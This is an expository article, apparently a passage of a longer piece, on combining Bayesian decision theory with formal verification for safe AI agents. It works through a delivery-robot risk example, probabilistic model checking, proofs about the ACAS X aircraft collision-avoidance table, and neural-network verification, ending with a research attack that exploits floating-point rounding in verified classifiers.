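# Bayesian decision theory and formal verification as a basis for provably safe AI agents

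## Bayesian decisions, stochastic models and formal proof

Bayesian decision theory, which developed in statistics and economics, is a mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent represents its beliefs as probabilities, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best average outcome. Formal verification is a branch of computer science that developed in the design of chips and software. It starts with a precise description of a system and a precise statement of what the system should do, then uses mathematical argument or exhaustive computer checking to prove that the system as described does it.

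Some AI safety researchers want to combine Bayesian decision theory with formal verification. An AI agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) would assign explicit probabilities to possible states of its surroundings and use a known rule to choose actions based on them. Its designers would prove that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. Engineers have done something similar for specialised systems such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems and mobile robots, but for general-purpose AI this is still mostly a research programme.

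A small example can illustrate most of the theory. A delivery robot has crossed a hospital corridor 100 times without a collision. Its operators want to send it across three more times and will accept at most a 5% chance of a collision. Two standard calculations using the same data give opposite answers about whether the risk is within that limit.

### What 100 safe crossings show

The probability of a collision on any single crossing, θ, is unknown but fixed. Classical statistics treats probability as a long-run frequency, so the claim that θ is below 1% is either true or false and cannot have a probability between 0 and 1. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, an introduction for reliability engineers, describes the alternative, in which probability measures belief and an engineer can sensibly say that θ is below 1% with probability 0.64.

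To get such a number, the engineer starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of θ that represents belief before any data come in. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data for each value of θ, assuming that value is the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that it sums to one.

posterior(θ) = likelihood of the data given θ × prior(θ) ÷ overall probability of the data

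For the corridor, the likelihood of 100 safe crossings is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. This is 90% if the collision rate θ is 0.1%, 37% if it is 1%, and 0.6% if it is 5%. If the engineer starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, highest at zero and falling steeply as θ increases.

This posterior is the distribution Beta(1, 101). For data with two possible outcomes, updating a beta distribution only requires counting. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which is the uniform distribution, we add the number of collisions to the first parameter and the number of safe crossings to the second. The mean of Beta(1, 101) is 1/102, a little under 1%, so the estimated collision probability stays above zero even when no collisions have been observed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the same prior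 and updating rule to component failures in self-driving vehicles.

The operators, though, care about three crossings and only indirectly about θ. If they knew θ, the probability of three safe crossings would be (1 − θ)³. Since they don't, they can average this expression over the posterior distribution, which gives a posterior predictive probability of 101/104. The risk of at least one collision is therefore 3/104, about 2.9%, and the robot may go.

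Suppose instead that they ask how high θ might plausibly be. The posterior puts 95% of its weight below u, where (1 − u)¹⁰¹ = 0.05, which gives u ≈ 2.9% per crossing. (The earlier 2.9% was the risk over three crossings, while this is the rate for each. The figures match by coincidence, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.) A robot with that rate has a 1 − (1 − 0.0292)³ ≈ 8.5% chance of a collision over three crossings, so it must stay where it is.

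| Further crossings | Risk averaged over the posterior | Risk at the 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 8.5% |

Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, and the operators could have meant either by "at most a 5% chance". The average is a reasonable guide for one robot on one afternoon, but it is much less reassuring for a thousand identical robots, because they all share the same unknown θ. On average, about 29 of them would be in collisions, but there is a 5% chance that θ is above the bound, in which case the expected number is more than 85. On the stricter reading, the robot would need 175 safe crossings before the chance of a collision in the next three, calculated at the bound, fell below 5%.

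In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction between an expected failure rate and a confidence bound, and warn that an assumption that is cautious for one can be dangerously optimistic for the other. They also see the prior as a weakness, because when the data contain no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on what the engineer assumed at the start. Botts reports that reliability studies do not choose priors consistently. One prior that Botts lists, which strongly favours reliable systems, would cut the corridor's averaged risk from 2.9% to about 1.2% on the same evidence.

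Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only partial prior knowledge. An engineer who cannot justify a whole prior distribution may still be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. For the corridor, the statement plus 100 safe crossings gives at least 95% confidence that the three-crossing risk is under 5%, whereas the uniform prior gives only 82%. This modest prior knowledge is enough to reverse the stricter verdict, provided that it is well founded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one way to use a proof in a Bayesian calculation is to verify a simple safety subsystem, such as an emergency stop, and take the prior knowledge from that.

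The analysis so far assumes that θ is constant and that crossings are independent. But θ can differ between shift change and midnight in the same corridor. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a vehicle separate failure probabilities for two sets of conditions, such as autumn–winter and spring–summer driving. Evidence from the old season then counts towards the new one only through the assessor's stated confidence that the new conditions are at least as safe.

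### Expected utility and a limit on risk

In decision theory, an agent needs utilities as well as probabilities to choose an action. Utilities are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if following this rule, which is a large part of why it became standard.

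Suppose completing the three deliveries has a utility of 1, a collision −30 and staying put 0. The expected utility of going is (101/104) × 1 − (3/104) × 30, or about 0.11, so the robot goes. If someone mops the floor and the collision risk rises to 20%, the expected utility of going falls to 0.8 − 6 = −5.2, and the robot stays. But if the load is urgent medicine and delivering it has a utility of 10, the expected utility at that risk is 8 − 6 = 2, and the robot goes even though the risk is four times the operators' limit.

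The arithmetic is correct. Under expected utility, a large enough benefit outweighs any finite harm. If the utilities are correct, this is a reasonable result, since medicine for a dying patient may well justify a 20% chance of bumping someone in the corridor. The case for a separate limit is that designers often have little confidence in their utilities, and that the people in the corridor may not be the ones who receive the medicine.

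Designers can limit the risk of collisions to some extent by raising the penalty for them. If no load is ever worth more than some maximum, and staying put is always possible, then a collision penalty of 19 times that maximum guarantees that the robot never accepts a risk above 5%. However, it also makes the robot far too cautious about small jobs. It would not move a load worth a tenth of the maximum unless the risk was below about half a percent. An infinite penalty is worse, because every crossing carries some risk and the robot would never leave its dock. The cleaner approach is to treat the risk limit as a separate constraint and maximise expected utility only among the courses of action that satisfy it.

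### Markov decision processes

A robot makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it as a finite set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, and a function that gives, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states that matter. In their example, a robot moves on a grid of six squares, and in one square the action "east" moves it east with probability 0.6 and leaves it in place with probability 0.4. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

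A world model is a mathematical description of how an agent's surroundings respond to what it does. A Markov decision process (MDP) is one kind of world model. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so every sequence of events in the MDP has a definite probability.

The corridor is easy to model this way. Each state records how many crossings remain and whether a collision has happened, and the actions are "cross" and "wait". But the model needs the probability that "cross" ends in a collision, and θ is unknown.

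In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Kwiatkowska and colleagues alter their grid so that two squares look identical to the robot. Any policy that reacts only to the current observation then has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A policy with memory can do so by going east twice, which raises the probability that the robot is in the right square, and then turning south.

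In the corridor the hidden fact is θ and the belief is Beta(1, 101). One more safe crossing turns it into Beta(1, 102), and another into Beta(1, 103). The chance of a collision is 1/102 on the next crossing and, if each earlier crossing is safe, 1/103 on the second and 1/104 on the third. If we treat each belief as a state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, with every number known.

### Writing and computing a safety property

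*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The verifier checks whether the property holds and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. This is a powerful tool for circuits and communication protocols. It is useless as it stands for the corridor, because the robot can hit something, and the verifier would return "no" with one unlucky crossing as the counterexample.

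Probabilistic model checking replaces "can it happen" with "how probable is it". According to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, the first algorithms date from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to check programs that toss coins as part of their normal operation. Later uses include a comparison of two airbag designs against safety standards. The properties come in a formal language, most often probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) or a relative of it. The operators' limit looks like this:

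P≤0.05 [ F≤3 collision ]

F stands for "eventually", the bound on F restricts it to the first three steps, and "collision" is a label on states. P≤0.05 requires the bracketed event to have a probability of at most 0.05, so the formula means that the probability of a collision within three crossings is at most 5%. Two more operators, G ("always") and U ("until"), cover much of what engineers want to state. For example, "¬collision U delivered" describes a run in which the robot delivers its load without a collision on the way. A formula of this kind is a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be.

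A property with a step limit is also easy to compute, by working backwards from the end. Once a collision has happened the risk is 1, and with no crossings left and no collision it is 0. With one crossing left, and 102 safe ones behind the robot, it is 1/104. With two left, the robot either collides now or survives to the case just solved:

1/103 + (102/103) × (1/104) = 2/104

With three left, the same step gives

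1/102 + (101/102) × (2/104) = 3/104

This is the same 2.9% as before, calculated with sums instead of an integral, and the verifier returns yes. With a fixed rate of 2.92% in place of the changing probabilities, the same three steps give 2.9%, 5.8% and 8.5%, and the verifier returns no. The method, called value iteration, needs only one round per step in the property. Properties without a step limit need more care, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the general problem for partially observable models is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

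The verifier assumes the agent will take the worst action wherever it has a choice, so a positive result holds for every policy the agent could follow. If the verifier instead chooses the best action each time, it produces a policy, which engineers call synthesis. In the corridor example, the policy with the least risk is to wait forever. This meets the specification but never completes the task, so the specification needs a goal as well as a limit on harm.

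Current tools handle both at once. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate one such tool, Storm, on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.63. They then find the longest expected game among policies that win at least 60% of the time. It is shorter than the longest expected game overall, which lasts 22.3 rounds. A policy that maximises expected length alone must therefore break the 60% requirement, which is the same kind of problem as the medicine one.

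The method can handle systems much larger than board games. One analysis of the Bluetooth protocol built models with more than ten billion states. The kind of system is a harder restriction than its size, because probabilistic model checkers work on models with explicit states, as Kwiatkowska (2025) points out in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, and a neural network does not come in that form.

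### The form of a guarantee

Every result of this kind has the form "relative to this model, this specification holds with at least this probability." The proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI builds its formal definition on the same parts. If the model's numbers come from data, the result also needs a second probability, the confidence that the model is right. In the corridor example, the 2.9% risk combines the two by averaging over the uncertainty about θ, while "with 95% confidence the risk is at most 8.5%" reports them separately. A guarantee that gives a single number should specify whether it is an average of this kind or a bound that holds with some confidence.

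The sentence can be true and the robot still unsafe, because the model may be wrong. In Volk and colleagues' game, letting the probability of each die face vary by 1/36 lowers the guaranteed chance of winning from 0.63 to 0.43, a much larger effect than the players' strategy can have. A die has only six faces, whereas Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone assign them probabilities. Bayesian learning does not solve this problem, because it only shifts belief among the hypotheses it started with. If the truth is not among them, a requirement theorists call realizability, more data may just produce confidence in the wrong hypothesis.

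The specification may also be wrong. Somebody has to choose which states to label a "collision", and if the label leaves out a frightened patient falling while dodging the robot, the proof does not cover such falls. Seshia and colleagues find it hard to say what a correct specification for an object recogniser would be. They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from everything around it.

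The verifier is software, so bugs or poorly chosen settings can make its results wrong. Loosening the numerical precision from one in a million to 0.1 makes Storm report a winning probability of 0.58 for the game whose true value is 0.63. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that finding an error in a proof gives no information about how often the system fails, which might be very often or almost never. They expected better techniques to shrink this problem considerably.

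Littlewood and Strigini were less hopeful about the implementation. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may differ from the actual product running in the corridor. A bridge designer allows for such differences by adding extra steel, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no equivalent for software, which has no well-defined notion of load to over-engineer against. The difference between the system in the proof and the deployed system is the proof-to-deployment gap, and it can open after the proof is finished. If a technician updates the robot's camera software on the evening after its hundredth crossing, the 100 safe crossings were made by a different system from the one now deployed.

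## An aircraft collision avoidance policy checked by proof

The corridor example used the same model to choose the robot's actions and to bound the risk. The work on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used separate models for choosing actions and checking safety. The designers used a Markov decision process to compute a table of advice for pilots. A separate team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University, wrote its own model of two aircraft in flight, proved which advice is safe in that model, and compared the results with the table. They disagreed in billions of situations. Some disagreements revealed faults in the table, but most arose because the two teams had used their models to answer different questions.

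The FAA intends ACAS X to replace TCAS, which it began developing in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, which has prevented many collisions but not the one over Überlingen in 2002, when TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Both TCAS and ACAS X are a last resort for when pilots and controllers have missed a conflict, and both give only vertical advice. ACAS X can issue 16 such advisories, for example "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also show "clear of conflict", which means the pilot doesn't need to act.

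The policy should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers picture the space around each aircraft as a hockey puck that no other aircraft should enter.

### Advice from a table of scores

TCAS uses geometric rules about flight paths. The designers of ACAS X wanted a method that takes uncertainty into account, because sensors are noisy and pilots do not all respond in the same way (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process. Each state includes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, the advisory in force and whether the pilot seems to be following it. The actions are the advisories, and the transition probabilities describe how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend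 or turn.

The designers then attached costs to events. A near mid-air collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one, because frequent alerts distract pilots and may teach them to ignore the system. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the task as weighing the likelihood and relative cost of whole sequences of future outcomes. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards, as in the corridor calculation, with costs in place of a bare probability of collision:

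score of an advisory = immediate cost + average, over the possible next states, of the best score available there

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 1 for an alert and 10,000 for a near mid-air collision. If alerting now leaves a collision risk of 1 in 100,000, its expected penalty is 1.1. Suppose that waiting one more second raises the risk to 5 in 100,000, but there is a 70% chance that the conflict will clear up without an alert. The expected penalty for waiting is then 0.5 for the risk plus 0.3 for a possible later alert, or 0.8 in total, so the best action is to wait, even though waiting makes a collision five times as likely. If waiting raised the risk to 1 in 1,000, its expected penalty would be more than 10 and the system would alert at once.

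The optimisation produces a table of scores for a grid of states. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points. It does not know the true state exactly, so it averages the scores over a probability distribution of possible states and picks the advisory with the best average. The corridor robot's 2.9% risk came from the same kind of averaging. ACAS X also calculates further scores during the flight to adjust the choice for factors outside the table, such as nearby ground or coordination with another aircraft that carries ACAS X.

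### Deriving a safe region

No table can rule out every near mid-air collision, since two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. A direct proof about the table was also infeasible, because it divides the space of encounters into about 29 million interpolation regions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore limited the question to where the other aircraft, known as the intruder, can be if following a given advisory is certain to avoid a near mid-air collision.

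The model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete events (the advisories) with continuous motion (the flight paths). It assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly, that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the intruder keeps a constant rate of climb or descent. The pilot who receives the advisory starts to comply within a fixed delay, usually up to five seconds, and then accelerates towards the advised rate at a minimum of a quarter of gravity (g/4). During the delay, the pilot may do anything within a set limit, including accelerating the wrong way.

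The simplest case takes only a few lines. Two aircraft fly level at the same height, head-on, closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second, and the pilot reacts immediately. Accelerating at g/4, about 8.04 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches the advised rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is

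H(t) = 25t − 25² ÷ (2 × 8.04) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

The aircraft loses 39 feet by not climbing at the full rate from the start. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster will be higher than H(t), so H(t) is the worst case. The encounter is safe if H(t) exceeds 100 feet by the time the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally. H(t) reaches 100 feet after 5.55 seconds, so the advisory is safe at any starting distance above 500 + 800 × 5.55, or about 4,940 feet.

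For an intruder at horizontal distance r and relative height h, closing at speed s, the same argument gives the condition

for every time t ≥ 0: |r − s·t| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100

In words, the intruder is always either outside the puck horizontally or below it. For descent advisories, "below" becomes "above". If the aircraft are not approaching head-on, the same calculation works with a narrower puck, because their straight tracks keep them some distance apart sideways.

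The safe distance depends heavily on how the pilot behaves before complying. If the pilot flies level for three seconds first, the safe distance in this example rises to about 7,340 feet. If the pilot instead accelerates downwards at g/3 for those three seconds, the aircraft ends up 48 feet lower and descending at 32 feet per second, and the safe distance is about 14,100 feet. Nearly half of that distance is needed only because the pilot might do the opposite of what the system advises.

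The calculation covers one advisory followed from start to finish. To cover changing advice and pilots who vary their response, Jeannin and colleagues wrote the encounter as a loop. On each pass, ACAS X keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that satisfies the region's condition, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft fly on for any length of time. They proved that if the intruder starts in the safe region, no sequence of passes leads to a near mid-air collision. The main step was to show that an intruder in the safe region stays there however the pilot complies. They checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The acceleration and the size of the puck are symbols in the theorem, so the proof still holds when engineers change their values.

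"Clear of conflict" gives the pilot no instruction, so it needs a separate test for safety. It counts as safe if the system could still issue a safe advisory one second later.

### Comparing the region with the table

Once the region is known, checking a table entry takes only simple arithmetic. The team looks up the advisory with the best score at a grid point and tests whether it satisfies the condition. A counterexample is a state where the table's advisory fails the test but another available advisory would pass. If every advisory fails, the state is "unresolvable" and is not counted as a counterexample.

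Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first tried this on run 12, the July 2014 version of the table, using only head-on encounters, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They then checked the whole grid of run 13 in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The 2016 paper repeated the check with a more lenient test that allows for later changes of advice.

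| Table and test | States examined | Counterexamples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on only, no pilot delay | 4,461,600 | 32,782 | 0.7% |
| Run 13, no pilot delay | 648.6 billion | 15.64 billion | 2.4% |
| Run 13, three-second delay | 648.6 billion | 15.16 billion | 2.3% |
| Run 13, later advice allowed | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million | up to 0.14% |

The 97.7% in the third row includes unresolvable states, so it is not the share of states in which the table is safe. The small improvement when the pilot reacts more slowly is also misleading, because a longer delay can make every alternative fail too, which moves the state from "counterexample" to "unresolvable". In the 2016 results, the number of unresolvable states rises with the delay.

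In one of the 2015 counterexamples, two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. If neither aircraft changes course or vertical speed, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. When one passes over the other, the climbing aircraft is about 1,000 feet higher.

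The table gives "do not climb" for this state. If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off about 155 feet above its starting height. The intruder keeps descending and is only 67 feet below when the two aircraft meet. Following the advice turns an encounter that would have ended safely into a near mid-air collision.

Jeannin and colleagues traced much of the problem to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and reported that work was under way to improve them. Their 2016 paper describes a very similar "do not climb" case, which the ACAS X team had also found through simulation and was correcting in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the other counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, which resolved a good number of them by changing its advice later in the encounter.

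Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that even the check of 648.6 billion states was a test of the table, not a proof about it. Each state is a grid point, and an aircraft in flight will almost always be between grid points. Interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner. The check also left out the scores that ACAS X calculates in flight, and it treated each state as known exactly.

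### Why the optimiser and the proof disagree

When the team showed its first results to the ACAS X engineers, the engineers objected that the test was too strict. It required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, but the table's scores are based on the assumption that the system can change its advisory later. When two aircraft are still far apart, the best policy is often to give no advisory or a mild one, and to issue a stronger one only if the conflict persists.

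Jeannin and colleagues responded with a second condition, "safeable", which an advisory meets if it is safe as it stands or if later advice can still make it safe. To test a climb advisory, they work out the lowest and highest paths the pilot might follow during the first few seconds. The advisory passes if the strongest climb would be safe from the end of the lowest path, or if the strongest descent would be safe from the end of the highest. KeYmaera X also checked the proof of this version.

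The number of counterexamples fell by a factor of at least 17 under each of the 16 combinations of delay and acceleration the team tried, though the stricter test covered only the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory yet in force. Most of the original disagreement was therefore about whether to count on future advice. The remaining counterexamples are more worrying because the table's advice in these states may be impossible to correct in time.

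In one of them, both aircraft are descending. The intruder is 300 feet higher, 1,500 feet away and descending faster. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The pilot takes five seconds to respond to the first advisory and would respond to a second only after seven. By then, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent can prevent a near mid-air collision. An immediate advisory to climb, strengthened later, would have prevented one.

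The number of counterexamples also depends heavily on what the model allows the pilot to do. With the longest delays in the study, the same table had 31.6 million safeable counterexamples when the pilot's acceleration before complying was limited to almost zero, and 898.7 million when the limit was g/2. Jeannin and colleagues accept that a pilot accelerating at g/2 during the delay may be unrealistic. An expected-cost calculation would weight that behaviour by its probability, but a worst-case proof fails the advisory if even one permitted path leads to a collision.

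The penalty for alerts is another source of disagreement. In the invented example above, waiting was the right choice because it reduced the expected penalty for unnecessary alerts by more than it increased the expected penalty for collisions. The proof allows no such trade-off. If waiting allows a collision and an immediate alert does not, then waiting is a counterexample, however unlikely the collision. Neither result is a mistake. A system that alerted whenever a collision was conceivable would fail the other requirement, that pilots keep trusting it.

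The optimiser, though, accounts for more intruder behaviour than the proof does. The hybrid model covers every way the pilot might comply but assumes the intruder flies in a straight line, whereas the Markov decision process gives some probability to intruders that turn or change their rate of climb. An advisory can therefore pass the proof's test and still carry a real risk in the designers' model. The counterexample counts leave out these disagreements because they include only cases where the table failed the proof's test.

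A second, separate model can also reveal an error in the first, as it did with the horizontal timing. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou had earlier applied probabilistic model checking to a Markov decision process based on the ACAS X design, but Jeannin and colleagues point out that such an analysis inherits many of the design's assumptions, along with the errors from dividing continuous flight into discrete steps. The disadvantage of using two models is that someone has to work out which of the billions of disagreements are errors and which are deliberate trade-offs, because the proof cannot distinguish them.

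In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the developers three ways of combining the safe regions with ACAS X. The designers could add a prohibitive penalty for advisories outside the safe region and recompute the table. They could add a similar penalty to the scores that ACAS X calculates in flight. Or a separate component could check the final choice and replace it with a safe advisory where necessary. Both penalty schemes leave open how large the penalty should be, the same problem as with the corridor robot's utilities. The separate check gives the strongest guarantee, provided that the model's assumptions hold, but it needs an extra component and a rule for the billions of states where no advisory passes.

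### Letting the intruder manoeuvre

The most restrictive assumption in this work is that the intruder flies in a straight line, because its pilot may also see the danger and react. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaced the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which the two aircraft are separate players. Even two pilots who both want to avoid a collision can choose conflicting manoeuvres, such as both climbing.

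In the vertical game, the intruder may change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit c. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot cannot count on seeing each change as it happens and must assume the worst. Where g/4 was enough against an intruder on a straight path, the pilot now accelerates at g/4 + c until the aircraft are separating vertically at the required rate, and then at c to maintain it. Whatever the intruder does, the relative acceleration is at least g/4 while that rate builds up, so the original safe region still applies. If c is g/4, the pilot must accelerate at g/2, twice as hard as before.

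This only works if the pilot's aircraft can out-accelerate the intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues explicitly assume this, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft that keeps getting in the way. In a separate game, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a maximum, but it cannot turn around and chase the pilot's aircraft. The safe region must therefore work for every closing speed in that range.

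The theorem's conclusion also changed. The earlier proofs showed that every way of complying with a safe advisory avoids a near mid-air collision. The game proofs show that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning at least one way of flying that works against everything the intruder is allowed to do. This is a stronger result about the intruder but a weaker one about the pilot, because a pilot who does only the minimum the original advisory requires may not be following the winning strategy. The game models also assume that the pilot responds without delay.

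Cleaveland and colleagues extended the safeable condition to an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, but left the horizontal version for future work. The proof for the simplest infinite-time model took 163 steps and 18 seconds to check, while the proof for the safeable model with a manoeuvring intruder took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with the real ACAS X table, so there is no count of the entries that would pass the new conditions.

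### Keeping the proof when the model changes

The safe region can be written in two forms. One is the condition "for every time t" given above, which is convenient for proofs but slow to evaluate. The other is a list of explicit inequalities, like the 4,940-foot rule in the example, which a computer can check quickly. The comparison with the table used the explicit form, so its results depend on a proof that the two are equivalent.

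The two formulas are equivalent only under certain conditions, for example that the size of the puck is not negative. These conditions are trivial, but they prevented the prover from substituting one formula for the other inside the larger safety proof. The original team had to transfer the proof by hand, using more than 200 proof commands. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, reduced this to 16. Their method treats a change to a model as a statement to prove, namely that the old version could do everything the new version can. Any safety property of the old version then holds for the new one. For the ACAS X region, the user only has to show that the required conditions hold where the formula changes.

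The 2026 work is valuable for maintaining proofs as a system changes. Engineers revise a system many times, and they are likely to stop writing proofs if each revision means redoing a long one by hand. The work does not make ACAS X safe in any additional situation or relax any assumption about pilots or intruders. Prebet and Platzer also used the method on a model of a braking car, to carry a proof from a controller that reacts instantly to one that checks its sensors at fixed intervals, as real software does.

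In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to be in operation on airliners around 2020. It is now a family of systems. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists Xa for commercial planes, Xu and sXu for large and small unmanned aircraft, and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. The published counterexample counts apply only to runs 12 and 13 of the table, but the safe regions can be reused for later versions because Jeannin and colleagues derived them without using the table. A new table only needs to be compared with these regions, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines for run 13. A neural network that replaces the table, as in one version of ACAS Xu, has no list of entries to check.

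## Verified systems that failed outside their proofs

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large unmanned aircraft, advises which way to turn. Its score table is more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware, so the developers tried replacing it with neural networks that fit into three megabytes. Networks have no table entries to check, so researchers needed another way to prove properties of them. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verification software. In simulation, aircraft that follow the networks' advice can still collide.

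### How a solver proves a property of a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple rule to it. In ACAS Xu the rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the network's scores roughly match those in the table.

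ACAS Xu has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. The networks are very small, with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters each.

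*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that searches a region of inputs for a counterexample, an input that violates a given property. If the solver establishes that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that no test would try.

A toy network shows how this works. It has one input x, two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them together. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit gives at most 1, so the output is at most 2, which is true but not good enough. The next step is to split on the first unit:

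- If x is positive or zero, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1.
- If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds. Because each case is linear, a standard algorithm called the simplex method can check it.

Splitting on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex avoids most of the splits. It starts from trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it repeatedly. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, which often leaves them with only one case. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

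Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and that one network always outputs "strong right" when an intruder is close by on the left. The check of another property, on a single network, ran out of time. Another check took 11 hours and produced a counterexample in which the network disagreed with the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. A further property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed for 35 of 36 networks. These failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

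### Rounding errors

The theory behind Reluplex uses real numbers, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error, but acknowledged that monitoring it does not guarantee that the verifier is sound, meaning that everything it reports as proved is true.

Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions and large numbers, keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. In the 32-bit version, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. Software libraries add the terms of a network's sums in different orders, so the same network gives slightly different outputs on different systems, and none of them exactly matches the function in the proof.

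In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these differences to attack verified networks. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and colour photographs instead of using ACAS Xu. The property to be verified was robustness, meaning that no change to the image within a fixed limit per pixel alters the classification. The verifier they used, MIPVerify, is "complete", meaning that it should return either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time.

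In their attack, Jia and Rinard first dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then used MIPVerify to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the classification. Finally, they made random changes of at most two ten-millionths to patches of the altered image, staying within the permitted limit, and kept those that brought the real software closer to misclassifying it.

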